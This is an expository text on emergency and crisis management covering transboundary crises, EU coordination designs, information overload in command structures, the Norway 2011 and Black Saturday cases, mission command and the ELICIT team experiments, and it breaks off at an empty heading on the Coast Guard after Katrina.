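*Surge capacity* is the ability to bring in far more people and supplies than normal services keep. It requires stockpiles, transport and advance paperwork, such as emergency credentialing systems that let a hospital quickly confirm that a volunteer is a nurse. Most surge plans rely on borrowing. Suppose ten regions each keep 20 spare ventilators, or 200 in all. If one region needs 150, the pool can cover it. If two regions need 150 each, the pool is 100 short, and every region that expects to be next has a reason to keep its own. After Hurricane Katrina, other states could send troops because the storm had spared most of the country. In early March 2020, when Italy asked its EU partners for protective equipment, no member state offered any at first, and France and Germany restricted exports.

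*Formal scaling procedures* set out in advance what triggers a larger response and who decides at each level. The trigger is hard to design because an automatic one can set off too large a response, while a discretionary one may go unused. In 2009, WHO's influenza alert phases measured how widely a new virus had spread, not how ill it made people. WHO's declaration of the highest phase for H1N1 influenza that June activated plans and vaccine contracts in some countries for a pandemic that turned out milder than they had prepared for. When Hurricane Katrina struck, the US national plan had an annex for catastrophes, under which federal agencies would send help without waiting for requests, but the homeland security secretary never invoked it.

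Organisations may also need to change procedures while they are using them. During the same pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) made its changes to incident command in small, rapid steps, according to Government Executive's *How to Marshal the Experts in a Crisis* (2014).

### Capacity that moves

A related paper, *Managing Transboundary Crises: Requirements for a Dynamic Response*, treats capacity as a stock of skills and equipment plus three abilities: sharing resources between organisations, staging them near the place of expected need, and recombining them for new tasks. It adds these abilities because an inventory of ventilators and trained staff does not show how quickly anyone can move them. Its cases are the 2001 anthrax letters in the US, SARS in China and Canada, and Hurricane Gustav in 2008.

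Before Hurricane Gustav reached Louisiana, officials had buses and trains ready, and nearly two million people left the south of the state. During the anthrax attacks, New York's public health laboratory received more suspicious samples than it could test, and staff from the CDC and the Department of Defense joined it to keep the testing going. Staging resources in advance suits a hurricane, which forecasters can track for days, but it is of little use when nobody knows where the harm will appear. In those cases, sharing and recombining resources probably matters more, and this depends on agreements that organisations make beforehand.

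### Why states remain unprepared

*Code red* (2017), Leiden University's report on Boin's inaugural lecture, gives his view that Western countries have become much better prepared since 2001, but only for disasters with a clearly defined ground zero. In the 2018 article, he argues that governments' two standard tools, coordination and centralisation, both work badly when a crisis crosses borders.

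Coordination requires knowing whom to coordinate, but in a transboundary crisis it is unclear which bodies matter and what authority they have, and there is little time to negotiate. Centralisation is cumbersome even within one country, and governments are reluctant to hand decisions to an international body. Frontex, the EU's border agency, had no power to make the main decisions when hundreds of thousands of migrants arrived in 2015, so it achieved little.

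The law reinforces this reluctance. Boin, Cadar and Donnelley note that national law usually provides a way to concentrate authority in an emergency, but international law does not, and most treaties make exceptions for emergencies. Legal authority therefore tends to return to national governments just when the crisis has spread beyond their borders.

Even successful centralisation can lose public support. In what Boin calls centralisation by stealth, the European Central Bank gained power during the financial crisis without much democratic control, and many citizens thought its decisions unjust.

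Boin is also sceptical of the main alternatives. Perrow's remedy was to simplify systems and disconnect them from one another, as IT staff do when they isolate a network to stop a virus. This works, but it gives up the benefits of the connections. Another option is to rely on citizens to recover by themselves. Boin accepts that people organise well in the first hours of a disaster, but many of those who stayed in New Orleans were poor, elderly or sick and had no means of rebuilding their lives.

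The remaining option is better institutions. Boin considers retraining national crisis bodies, strengthening international ones and building new ones, and finds drawbacks in each. He expects real progress only after a disastrous crisis. What followed COVID-19 partly supports this view. The EU created a health emergency authority in 2021, and WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, but both deal with the kind of crisis that had just happened.

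Boin may be too pessimistic about coordination. He cites a Dutch board on which private firms and government prepare for cyber disasters together, though he doubts such arrangements would work internationally. Moorkamp (2020), writing about the coronavirus response, argues that the participants in a transboundary crisis can manage both coordination and centralisation.

### A European network or a European lead agency

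If governments built a joint capacity, they would have to decide whether to spread it among many bodies or concentrate it in one. *Building European Union capacity to manage transboundary crises* (Boin, Busuioc and Groenleer, 2014) compares a decentralised network with a more centralised lead agency on sensemaking, coordination and legitimacy. *Building joint capacity* (2011), a working-paper version, calls the two designs the multi-agency and single-agency models.

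| | Network of specialised bodies | One lead agency |
|---|---|---|
| Sensemaking | Experts notice trouble in their own field, but nobody has to combine their reports | One office receives all the reports, but may fail to understand them |
| Coordination | Members can adjust to one another, but cannot settle political disputes | One body can set priorities, if governments give it the power |
| Legitimacy | Governments keep control, but the public may not know who is responsible | The public can see who is responsible, but may reject the agency's right to decide |

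Boin, Busuioc and Groenleer conclude that Europe's network was the logical result of its growth in fragments and sudden bursts. This history is not evidence that a network performs better. They expect the network's shortcomings to require some elements of a lead agency, and think the resulting hybrid may suit the EU uniquely well. They discuss likely strengths and weaknesses without measuring results, so the case for a hybrid is plausible but untested.

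Later proposals differ on how far to centralise. Risk & Regulation's *Building transboundary crisis management capacities* recommends bringing the capacities now scattered across policy fields together at EU level. Boin and Lodge, in *Enhancing the EU's Transboundary Crisis Management Capacity*, propose two small hub units instead. Both proposals could help with sensemaking, since a hub can collect reports without commanding anyone, but neither would stop a government from cutting off its neighbour's electricity. Cabane and Lodge, in *Dealing with Transboundary Crises in the European Union*, consider four approaches, from improvised responses to stronger central capacity, and conclude that there is no single solution.

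### Theory or checklist

The building blocks are closer to a checklist than to a theory that predicts success. Ansell and colleagues call their paper exploratory and say they want to stimulate discussion. They identified the blocks by looking back at known crises, which is a reasonable way to find candidates but cannot show how often a response with all four blocks fails or one without them succeeds. They also do not say how much of each block is enough, or whether more of one can make up for a lack of another.

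TransCrisis, an EU-funded research project that ran from 2015, came closer to a testable claim. Its key hypothesis, according to Boin, Cadar and Donnelley, is that an effective and legitimate response becomes more likely if leaders and institutions carry out seven tasks effectively. The tasks are detection, sensemaking, decision-making, coordination, meaning-making (giving the public an account of events), communication and accountability. But the hypothesis is nearly circular, because if observers count coordination as effective only when the response goes well, the two will always appear together. A proper test would measure the tasks separately from the outcome, for instance by comparing how many hours agencies took to agree on a common map with how many people died.

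It is also unclear which crises the theory covers. Boin, Cadar and Donnelley say that Europe has not undergone many transboundary crises, while another document from the same project, LSE's *D7.2 Summary of key research findings and policy recommendations*, says that very few crises lack transboundary characteristics. If the second statement is right, "transboundary" is a matter of degree, and the most useful prediction is that crises get harder to manage as they cross more boundaries. *Transboundary Crises Through the Eyes of Policymakers* examines how policymakers perceived 81 such crises. A set that large could help test the prediction, but the test would also need crises confined to one place and sector for comparison.

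### Scoring readiness

TransCrisis also turned its list of tasks into a survey of readiness, which Boin, Cadar and Weller describe in *The Rise of Transboundary Crises*. The survey reduces the seven tasks to five by combining decision-making with coordination, and meaning-making with communication. Users choose whether to assess the organisations involved in a particular crisis, a single organisation or a whole policy sector. They then assign weights to three categories (preparation, available means and legitimacy), collect evidence, grade each answer and enter the results on a dashboard that can track changes over time. The questions should be answerable without deep knowledge of the organisation.

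The user's choice of weights can change the overall score a great deal. An agency that scores 80 out of 100 for preparation, 50 for means and 20 for legitimacy gets 65 overall if the weights are 60, 30 and 10 per cent, but 41 if they are 20, 30 and 50 per cent. An agency can use the score to follow its own progress if it keeps the weights fixed, but two agencies with different weights cannot compare totals. A high total can also hide a serious gap, because good plans do not compensate for a public that refuses to follow them.

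Transboundary crises pose a further difficulty. Adding up several organisations' scores shows how well each is prepared, but the main problem is often between them. In the electricity case, the grid operators might all have scored well individually.

Boin, Cadar and Weller say the tool still needs testing against known failures and successes. The test would have to hide the outcomes from the scorers, since people who know that an agency failed tend to find weaknesses in it. Scoring agencies before a crisis would be better still. The Global Health Security Index, a separate survey of 195 countries' readiness for epidemics, happened to do this for countries when it was published in October 2019, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. It ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, and within about a year both had among the highest COVID-19 death rates of any rich country.

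## Information overload at the top of a command structure

A country can have good plans and full stockpiles and still respond slowly if every important question has to pass through a few people. In a command structure, reports and requests travel up and decisions travel down. As an emergency grows, more requests arrive, but the commander has no more time to deal with them.

The organisation theorist Jay Galbraith gave the classic account of this problem in *Organization Design* (1974), which treats organisations as processors of information. He argued that the less people know about a task before they start, the more information they have to exchange while doing it. Rules and plans cover the cases people foresaw. Other cases, or exceptions, go up the hierarchy to a manager who can see all the units they affect. This works while exceptions are rare, but in a crisis they are common.

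According to Galbraith, an organisation can cut the number of exceptions by keeping spare time and equipment, or by giving each unit everything it needs to finish a job alone. It can also handle more exceptions by investing in information systems or letting units deal with each other directly. Otherwise, its work takes longer than planned. A factory can tolerate such delays, but in firefighting they lead to more deaths and destroyed houses.

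### How a queue grows

Suppose that a commander can decide 12 requests an hour, or one every five minutes on average. Requests arrive at random, and some take longer to decide than others. On the standard assumptions of queueing theory, the average time in hours from a request's arrival to its decision is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity and arrivals are both numbers per hour.

| Requests per hour | Share of the commander's time in use | Average number of undecided requests | Average time to a decision |
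|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 1 | 10 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 3 | 20 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 11 | 60 minutes |
| 12 or more | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

A commander who can decide 12 requests an hour and receives nine has a quarter of the time free and may see no reason to ask for help. If requests rise to 11 an hour, the work increases by about a fifth but the delay triples. At 18 an hour, the backlog grows by about six every hour. After four hours, 24 requests are waiting, and a new one will take about two hours to reach a decision.

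Removing the commander can also cause overload. If 500 organisations coordinate through one hub, they need 499 links, whereas full mutual contact requires 124,750. If each link takes a one-minute call a day, the hub spends more than eight hours a day on the telephone, but with full mutual contact all 500 organisations do. Smaller emergencies also involve many organisations. Eide, Haugstveit and colleagues (2013), in *Inter-organizational Collaboration Structures during Emergency Response*, asked 11 representatives of Norwegian emergency agencies and supporting bodies about a hypothetical chemical accident, and identified more than 45 actors who would take part. Full mutual contact among them would require more than 990 links.

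These calculations leave out a good deal. Requests come in bursts, for example when the wind changes, and people who get no answer ask again, so overload creates more requests. Commanders under pressure may decide faster and less carefully. Some people stop waiting and act on their own, which shortens the queue but may undermine someone else's work. The formula also assumes every request is clear. Daft and Lengel (1986) distinguish uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from equivocality, where people interpret the same data in conflicting ways. Faster reporting helps with uncertainty but may do nothing for equivocality.

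### Experiments with groups of five

In the late 1940s Alex Bavelas, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began to test how the shape of a communication network affects a group's work. Harold Leavitt published the best-known of these experiments in 1951. Five men sat round a table with partitions between them and passed notes through slots, some of which the experimenter had closed. Each man had a card with five symbols from a set of six, and the group had to find the one symbol that appeared on every card. In the *wheel*, four men could write only to the fifth, the hub. In the *circle*, each could write to his two neighbours. Leavitt also tested a chain and a Y shape.

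The wheel groups soon learned to send everything to the man in the middle, who worked out the answer and sent it back. They needed fewer messages and made fewer errors than the circle groups, and their fastest times were shorter. The circle groups had no stable leader, but their members enjoyed the work more.

Other researchers then tried harder tasks, such as arithmetic problems in which each member held some of the figures. In Marvin Shaw's 1964 review of the results, the more centralised network was faster in 14 of 18 comparisons on simple tasks, but the less centralised one was faster in all 18 on complex tasks. Shaw attributed this to *saturation*, meaning that the person in the middle had so many messages to handle and so much to work out that everyone else had to wait, as in a queue where each decision takes longer.

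In another experiment at the same institute, each group had to find the one marble its members had in common. Groups did this easily when the marbles had plain colours, but members had no agreed names for cloudy, mottled ones. Circle groups became much better at identifying the mottled marbles with practice, apparently because members could question each other until they shared a vocabulary. Wheel groups improved less.

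In 1955 Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon gave groups time between problems to discuss how to divide the work. Groups that found an efficient division were about equally fast in every network, but circle groups rarely found one. So the disadvantage of a decentralised network may shrink if its members have already agreed who does what, which is an argument for joint exercises. All these experiments used small groups, mostly students, on puzzles with a known answer, so they are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how strong it would be in a real command post.

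### Why officials exaggerate

The students had nothing to gain by misleading each other, whereas a hospital that wants ventilators has a reason to overstate its need. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, analyse this problem for a company with two divisions, but the mathematics applies equally well to two neighbouring regions that must each decide how strict their epidemic rules should be. The result for region 1 is

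π₁ = K₁ − (d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two regions' decisions, θ₁ is the decision that would suit region 1's conditions, and K₁ is the best result region 1 could achieve. The first squared term is the loss from a decision that fits the region badly, and the second is the loss from a decision that differs from the neighbour's. δ measures how much coordination matters. Only region 1's manager knows θ₁. That manager maximises λπ₁ + (1 − λ)π₂, where λ is ½ for someone who cares equally about both regions and 1 for someone who cares only about their own.

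Under decentralisation, the managers send each other messages and then each decides. Under centralisation, they report to a headquarters that wants the best total for both regions and makes both decisions. Its choice for region 1 is

d₁ = γE[θ₁] + (1 − γ)E[θ₂], where γ = (1 + 2δ)/(1 + 4δ)

and E[θ₁] and E[θ₂] are its estimates after reading the reports. If δ is 1 and the estimates are 10 and 0, it sets the rules at 6 and 4. The first manager wanted something closer to 10 and so has a reason to report a higher figure. Headquarters expects this and discounts the report, so in the end it learns only roughly how serious things are.

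As coordination becomes more important, headquarters compromises more between the managers, which gives them more reason to exaggerate to it. Managers who decide for themselves have less reason to exaggerate to each other, because each increasingly needs to know what the other will do. Suppose each manager puts three quarters of the weight on their own division's profit (λ = ¾). When the importance of coordination, δ, is 1, a manager would like headquarters to overestimate local conditions by 29 per cent and the other manager to overestimate them by 74 per cent. When δ is 10, the figures are 47 and 53 per cent. Reports to headquarters are always more accurate than reports between managers, but the difference shrinks as coordination becomes more important.

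Alonso and colleagues find that centralisation is better only if the need for coordination (δ) and the managers' bias towards their own regions (λ) are both large. If λ is at most 17/28, or about 0.61, decentralisation is better for every finite δ above zero. According to their formulas, when δ is 1 and λ is 0.6, the loss from bias and poor information is about 8 per cent smaller under decentralisation. If δ is still 1 but managers care only about their own region, the loss is 40 per cent smaller under centralisation.

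Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008) introduces the paper with the American debate after 2001 over whether to put one director above the intelligence agencies. The paper's model suggests that the answer depends on how much the agencies put their own interests first and how badly they need to coordinate. This supports the case for central command of scarce equipment, because responders compete for it. But the model assumes a neutral headquarters that reads every report without delay, so it leaves out the queue of reports waiting to be read.

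### Norway, 22 July 2011

On 22 July 2011 a terrorist killed 77 people in Norway by bombing the government offices in Oslo and then shooting people at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. Ten minutes after the explosion, a member of the public told the police that a man in police uniform, holding a pistol, had got into a grey van, and gave its number plate. The person who took the call knew that the information was important and brought it to the operations centre. According to PRI's *Norway shooting report* (2012), it lay there for 20 minutes, and after somebody passed it on, nobody read it for two hours.

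The operations centre of a small police district was supposed to lead the response on Utøya. Norway's 22 July Commission (2012) found that telephone calls overwhelmed this centre, which had too few staff. *Does the Norwegian Police Force Need a Well-Functioning Combat Mindset?* adds that the only operations officer on duty called the Oslo centre but got no answer. Nobody kept the log up to date, so the officer who took over did not know the current situation. Police units misunderstood where to meet and missed each other.

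The police also added to their own queue by telephoning officers to call them in. Oslo's municipal emergency planning agency used text messages instead, which took little effort and brought a quick response. After his arrest, the terrorist claimed that two other cells were planning attacks. The police sent out a nationwide alert, but few received it because the alert system, which had taken six years to develop, had never been systematically tested.

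Oslo University Hospital coped much better. Its staff followed a detailed plan, which left the leaders time to assess incoming reports. The leaders noticed that some routines could cause a backlog if very many patients arrived, so they changed those routines. This is what we would expect from Galbraith's account, since the plan dealt with the foreseeable cases and left the leaders free to handle the exceptions.

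*Incident Command and Information Flows in a Large-Scale Emergency Operation* (Rimstad, Njå and colleagues, 2014) examines how information reached the commanders, using evaluation reports, media coverage and interviews with the incident, fire, medical and ambulance commanders. Each rescue service passed information to its own commander, and the commanders, who had strong ties to each other, combined it at the command post. They also received important and novel information through weak, informal ties to people at the edge of the operation. Requiring every report to go through the official channel might have shortened the commanders' queue of reports, but it might also have cut them off from some of the information they most needed.

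The commission concluded that attitudes, culture and leadership mattered more than structure, and found few cases in which formal organisation had been the limiting factor. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that one officer was running an operations centre alone. The commission did recommend better staffing for such centres and a national centre that could expand in a crisis.

### Black Saturday, 7 February 2009

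In Victoria's Black Saturday bushfires, information also failed to reach the people who needed it, mainly because of a rule about who could release it. The fire that started near Kilmore East killed about 120 people. The incident control centre at Kilmore was responsible for managing it, and only the incident controller could approve public warnings. According to the Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission's *The Kilmore East fire*, the fire was first reported at 11:49, and a controller qualified for the largest incidents arrived at about 16:30.

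By three in the afternoon, staff at another centre, Kangaroo Ground, feared that the fire could reach the town of Kinglake. According to Kissane and Cooke's *Fires Royal Commission*, the staff drafted several warnings, but their superiors repeatedly forbade them to issue any. The centre's manager, Jason Lawrence, testified that he tried several times to reach people with the authority to approve the warnings but could not get through (quoted in Belshaw, 2009).

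An urgent warning finally went out at 5:20 pm. A volunteer testified that Kangaroo Ground issued one then, after learning that Kilmore's communications had failed. But according to Kissane's *Black Saturday*, the royal commission's report traces a 5:20 message to Kilmore. The state control centre received that message 21 minutes later, and it appeared on the fire service's website at 5:55. By then, many people in the fire's path were already fighting the flames.

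The only person who could approve a warning could handle none of the other centre's requests, however many there were. A rule that let any centre warn the public if it could not reach the controller within, say, ten minutes would have removed this obstacle.

Au's *Analysis of command and control networks on Black Saturday* uses the royal commission's reports to reconstruct who contacted whom. Early in the afternoon, information moved well in both directions between the state and regional centres, but several local groups had no connection to this main network. As the fire grew, Kangaroo Ground became the busiest point in the network and held much of the information, while the Kilmore controller, who had formal authority, had little contact with anyone. The commission did not set out to record every message, so some of the missing links may be gaps in the record.

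The royal commission also criticised the state control centre because no one person was in charge there. The response therefore had too much central control over warnings but too little central direction overall. Au counts four places that originated warnings and thinks that so many sources may have confused the public. Letting more people issue warnings carries that risk, though in this case the delays seem to have done more harm.

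### Triage, deputies and liaison officers

Triage means sorting requests by urgency. If three of the eleven requests an hour in the earlier example are urgent, and the commander interrupts other work to handle them, those three take just under seven minutes on average, but the other eight take 80. The overall average is still 60 minutes, because triage changes who waits without reducing the total wait. Triage also depends on someone recognising that a request is urgent and on the next person reading it.

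Adding a second decision-maker has a much larger effect. If a deputy with full authority takes requests from the same queue, the average falls from 60 minutes to a little over six. If each has a separate queue with half the requests, it falls to about nine. However, the two may make contradictory decisions, which having a single commander is supposed to prevent. Delegating decisions to the field, as in mission command, keeps many requests out of the queue.

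People also need to hear why a request was refused. After fires in Victoria in January 2026, a volunteer brigade captain complained that the control centre had declined repeated requests for overnight patrols and extra crews "with no explanation", the Euroa Gazette reported. The centre may have had good reasons, such as a worse fire elsewhere, but crews who don't know why they were refused can't tell whether to ask again.

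Liaison officers reduce the number of links needed. Suppose the 500 organisations form 25 groups of 20, with full contact inside each group, and each group has one liaison officer who meets the other 24 officers. This requires 5,050 links, about 4 per cent of the number for full contact, and any organisation can reach any other through at most two liaison officers. However, each officer has 43 contacts to maintain, and may shorten or misunderstand what they pass on. Informal ties like those in Oslo are a useful check on such omissions and errors.

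### Shared displays and the Dutch system

If everyone can look up the same information, fewer people need to ask the commander for it. A *common operational picture* is a display of crisis information, usually a map with text, that several organisations share. Dutch law requires one. *A Decade of Netcentric Crisis Management* (Wolbers, Treurniet and Boersma, 2023) traces the Dutch system to a critical 2005 report on how information was exchanged in earlier emergencies, including the 2000 fireworks depot explosion in Enschede. Commanders had been making decisions based on outdated information, sometimes about problems that people in the field had already solved.

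The Dutch borrowed the term "netcentric" from the armed forces. In the military version, units see the same up-to-date picture and choose their own actions within the commander's intent. The Dutch government began testing a civil version in 2007, and a 2010 law required each of the country's 25 safety regions to produce a shared picture within a set time. The law also created the post of information manager at each level of command. Each service updates its own part of the picture, and a main page shows what matters to all the services.

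Wolbers and colleagues, one of whom advised on introducing the system, report that the system works fairly well among a limited number of organisations that know it and each other. They identify five recurring difficulties. By the time information managers have assembled a complete picture, the situation has often changed. Organisations that don't trust each other hold information back. At the strategic level, officials use information to defend their policies. In long crises, people struggle to judge what others still need to hear, and easily counted figures can crowd out other considerations. Large networks are hard to include because the system requires training and staff that outsiders lack. The COVID-19 pandemic brought in many unfamiliar organisations, and the first evaluations found that a common picture worked badly for a network of that size.

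Some of these difficulties come from the idea that a shared picture is simply a store of facts. Boersma and Wolbers (2021), in *Foundations of Responsive Crisis Management*, call this the *information warehouse*. Staff collect and verify information, and authorised users take out what they need. The alternative is a *trading zone*, a physical or online space where people from different organisations discuss what the information means for each of them and negotiate what to do. They do not have to agree on everything, and a partial picture is enough.

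Suppose a water authority reports a moderate risk that a dike will fail within two days. A mayor may conclude that evacuation can wait, while a hospital that needs a full day to move its patients may conclude that it has to start now. Both have read the same accurate report, so more data would not help them, and they need to talk to each other. Many existing tools do little to support such conversations because they mainly convey facts, as Steen-Tveit notes in *Using a Public Safety Radio Network for Information Negotiation*.

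But discussion takes the time that a shared display is supposed to save. Wolbers and colleagues observe that people under time pressure tend to skip discussion, and that the unresolved disagreements return later in the operation. A reasonable compromise is to put routine facts, such as road closures and bed numbers, on the display without discussion, and to discuss only the few items that organisations are likely to interpret differently. Somebody still has to pick out those items quickly, which is again a form of triage.

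## Mission command and authority that moves with expertise

The armed forces designed their shared displays for units that could act on what they saw without asking permission. Such units need *mission command*, in which senior commanders state the purpose and limits of an operation and subordinates decide how to carry it out.

### An order that can survive a surprise

Suppose a river is rising towards a hospital. The commander of the flood response tells a rescue team to move 80 patients to a school on higher ground before dark, because the hospital's generator will probably fail overnight. The team must keep off the north bridge, which ambulances need. This order contains a purpose (nobody should depend on the generator), an end state (all 80 patients somewhere safe by dusk) and a limit. The commander provides boats and crews, but lets the team leader choose the route and which patients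 to move first.

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines the *commander's intent* as a statement of purpose and end state. It should fit in a short paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember, and commanders should deliver it in person when possible so that subordinates can ask questions. Subordinates may then have to show that they understood it. In April 1864, during the American Civil War, Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the army facing him and damage the enemy's resources. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman replied within days, and added that he would keep the enemy too busy to send troops against Grant.

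Now suppose the team finds the school flooded too. If there is time and the radio works, the leader reports this and recommends another destination. Otherwise the leader has to judge whether a change serves the commander's purpose and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting the rest of the operation. A church hall on a hill would clearly serve the purpose, but it might still be a bad choice if another team is bringing 200 people there, which the leader may have no way of knowing. According to the Army, a subordinate who is unsure whether to wait or act should act, as long as the action fits the intent, and should report as soon as possible.

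The Army treats this initiative as a duty. Subordinates should, as far as possible, report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it, so an overloaded commander who fails to answer does not delay them. On Black Saturday, by contrast, staff at Kangaroo Ground could not warn the public without the controller's approval, and they could not reach the controller.

Under mission command, how much a commander should delegate depends on the situation. The Army advises tighter control when many units have to act in close sequence, when the legal or ethical position is unclear, or when people are poorly trained or do not know each other. The right level of control can change within a single operation. Landing troops by helicopter requires exact timing, but the troops need much less direction once they are on the ground.

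### From Prussia to current doctrine

Mission command grew out of Prussia's defeat by Napoleon at Jena in 1806. Reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, issued only essential orders and left tactics to his subordinates. He thought the advantage a commander expected from constant intervention was "largely illusory", because the commander took over other people's work and ended up with more than one person could do. The German army wrote the approach, later known as *Auftragstaktik* (roughly, "mission tactics"), into its regulations in 1888.

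The British Army adopted mission command in the late 1980s, largely under the influence of Field Marshal Nigel Bagnall. Under its doctrine, commanders likewise explain what effect they want and why, provide the resources, and use as few controls as they can. The doctrine also stresses unity of command and a clear main effort, so subordinates know which task matters most when they cannot do everything.

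The U.S. Army's *Understanding mission command* lists the six principles of the 2012 American doctrine. The 2019 doctrine simplified them and added competence. The last column below gives the likely result when a principle is missing.

| Principle | What it requires | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Enough training and experience to judge the alternatives | Freedom to act produces more mistakes |
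| Mutual trust | Confidence, built through shared work, that others are able and reliable | Superiors interfere and subordinates ask before every step |
| Shared understanding | A common view of the situation and the purpose | Units work on different problems |
| Commander's intent | A short statement of purpose and end state | Nobody can tell which departures from the plan are acceptable |
| Mission orders | Orders that state the result and leave the method open | People follow instructions that are out of date |
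| Disciplined initiative | Action within the intent when orders no longer fit | People wait, or act at cross purposes |
| Risk acceptance | Judgement about which risks are worth taking | Everyone waits for better information |

The Army also wants commanders to stand by subordinates who make good-faith mistakes during training, when mistakes do less harm. Officers who have seen a colleague punished for an honest mistake will probably ask permission next time, regardless of doctrine.

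The Army supports its case with historical examples, such as the invasion of Sicily in 1943. High winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their landing zones, and small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found. Some German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure. The Army chose a success as its example, and the scattering helped by confusing the enemy. Scattered action has no such advantage in a civil emergency such as a flood or an epidemic, where there is no enemy to confuse.

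### When leaders can watch everything

Mission command was partly a response to poor communications. In the nineteenth century a general often could not direct a distant unit, but better technology removed that limit. During the Vietnam War senior American officers sometimes hovered in helicopters above a firefight and gave orders to the company below. In 2009 the defence analyst P. W. Singer described a four-star general who spent two hours watching drone video and then personally chose the size of the bomb.

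The general may have chosen well, but he spent two hours doing a junior officer's job while his own work waited, and the junior officer learned to expect a call. A live picture can also make commanders think they know more than they do, because a camera shows a compound from above but not what the troops nearby have learned from residents. Boin and 't Hart describe a similar failure in civil crises, where leaders who want complete information receive a flood of patchy and contradictory reports, and put off urgent decisions while they look for better ones.

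Peacetime habits can also undermine mission command. According to Joint Base Langley-Eustis, an American military base, General Stephen Townsend, then head of Army training, thought many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". Senior leaders partly blamed mandatory training, which had left junior leaders little room to lead. A ministry that introduces mission command on the first day of a crisis can expect more trouble than an army that has taught it for years.

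### The ELICIT experiments

The US Department of Defense paid for a computer game that lets researchers compare command structures under controlled conditions. In ELICIT (Experimental Laboratory for Investigating Collaboration, Information-sharing and Trust), a team of 17 has to work out who will carry out a fictional terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when it will happen. The software gives each player four of 68 short clues, two at the start, one after five minutes and one after ten. No player can solve the problem alone. Players can send each other clues or post them on common screens, but they cannot talk.

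In the hierarchical version, a leader supervises four team leaders, each with three analysts and one of the four questions. In the self-organising version, which researchers call an *edge* organisation, nobody has a rank or a fixed question.

For *Knowledge Sharing as a Contingency in the Design of Counterterrorism Organizations*, Nissen and Leweling (2010) ran 16 sessions with four teams, mostly graduate students with military or government experience. In half the sessions, players could share only clues. In the other half, they could also send each other their best guesses at the whole solution. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

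| What players could share | Structure | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clues and guesses | Self-organising | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Clues and guesses | Hierarchy | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Clues only | Self-organising | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Clues only | Hierarchy | 0.47 | 0.60 |

Across all sessions, self-organising teams were significantly faster than hierarchical ones but not significantly more accurate. Their speed advantage came entirely from the sessions in which players could share guesses. Sharing guesses improved accuracy under both structures, but it slowed the hierarchical teams, perhaps because players waited for their team leaders' views.

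These results are weaker than they look. Nissen and Leweling analysed 210 individual answers, but these came from only four teams, and teammates influence each other. In the clues-only sessions, one team always worked as a hierarchy and another always organised itself, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of structure from differences between the two teams.

An earlier report, *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations* (Leweling and Nissen, 2007), found that teams that moved from hierarchy to self-organisation did as well as before or better. Teams that moved the other way did worse at first and then recovered. The report may draw on the same sessions, so it is not separate confirmation, but it suggests that imposing a commander on a group that already works by itself temporarily harms its performance, possibly during the most important hours of an emergency.

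Trust changed the result in a later experiment. Powley and Nissen (2009), in *Trust-Mistrust as a Design Contingency*, put 136 military officers and government employees into teams of 17. They told some teams that members were well qualified and shared information freely, and warned others to "be wary of moles and free-riders". In the hierarchies, the software restricted which common screens most members could use. Self-organising teams that had heard the encouraging message were the fastest and most accurate. Among the warned teams, hierarchies were faster than self-organising teams and about as accurate.

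This fits the Army's view that mission command depends on trust. It also gives a reason to prefer hierarchy among strangers, since the hierarchies' performance varied less with trust. But the hierarchies were slower when members had been encouraged to trust each other, which is hard to explain. Powley and Nissen call for repeating the experiment with more thorough checks that the messages changed how much people trusted each other.

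Stanton, Walker and Sorensen raise a more basic problem in *Phase Space Shifts in Command Structures in Networked Systems*. They used ELICIT records from seven sites in several countries to reconstruct who had actually communicated with whom, and found that both kinds of team had drifted towards much the same star-shaped pattern, in which information flows to a few people in the middle. This happened because the task has one fixed answer that somebody has to assemble from scattered pieces, as in Leavitt's card puzzle, where the wheel also did well. The experiments may therefore have compared two official structures that people largely ignored. Stanton and colleagues suggest using a task that keeps changing and has no fixed end, which would also be closer to a real crisis.

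Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers also built software agents to play the game (Alberts, 2019, *Introduction to ELICIT*). In runs with these agents, Manso found that more networked teams developed more shared awareness, but that a middle form called "coordinated" took the least effort for its results. The agents imitate patterns seen in human players, so they are a weak guide to how people would act in untested situations.

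*The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* reports a much larger experiment, in which 1,620 people solved problems together on an online platform. Centralised networks helped groups explore new solutions, because the people at the centre stopped those at the edge from influencing one another directly. When everyone can see everyone else's guess, a group may settle early on a wrong answer. A self-organising team in an emergency therefore needs some way to protect dissent, such as asking members separately for their first assessments.

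### Self-synchronisation

Advocates of networked forces hope that well-informed units will also coordinate without orders, working from a shared display and the commander's intent. This is called *self-synchronisation*. Suppose two companies are to secure the two ends of a valley. If the first sees on the display that a landslide has stopped the second, it can cover both ends before anyone tells it to. The commander follows the overall progress and steps in only when necessary. Manso and Moffat have tried to measure how far teams self-synchronise by the degree of order or disorder in what their members collectively believe.

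Wolbers and colleagues conclude that civil crisis responders have not yet adopted self-synchronisation, and that nobody has found a robust alternative. A shared display can show the fire service and the water authority the same flood, but it cannot give them a common intent, because no commander is in charge of both. In some Dutch emergencies, agencies with different responsibilities gave the public conflicting messages about the same threat. Even in armies, subordinates do not always know how to turn a commander's intent into action.

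A civil network could agree on a limited intent before a crisis, such as restoring power to hospitals first. This would guide the many decisions that affect hospitals, but it would not resolve conflicts over goals the members had avoided discussing.

### The Coast Guard after Katrina

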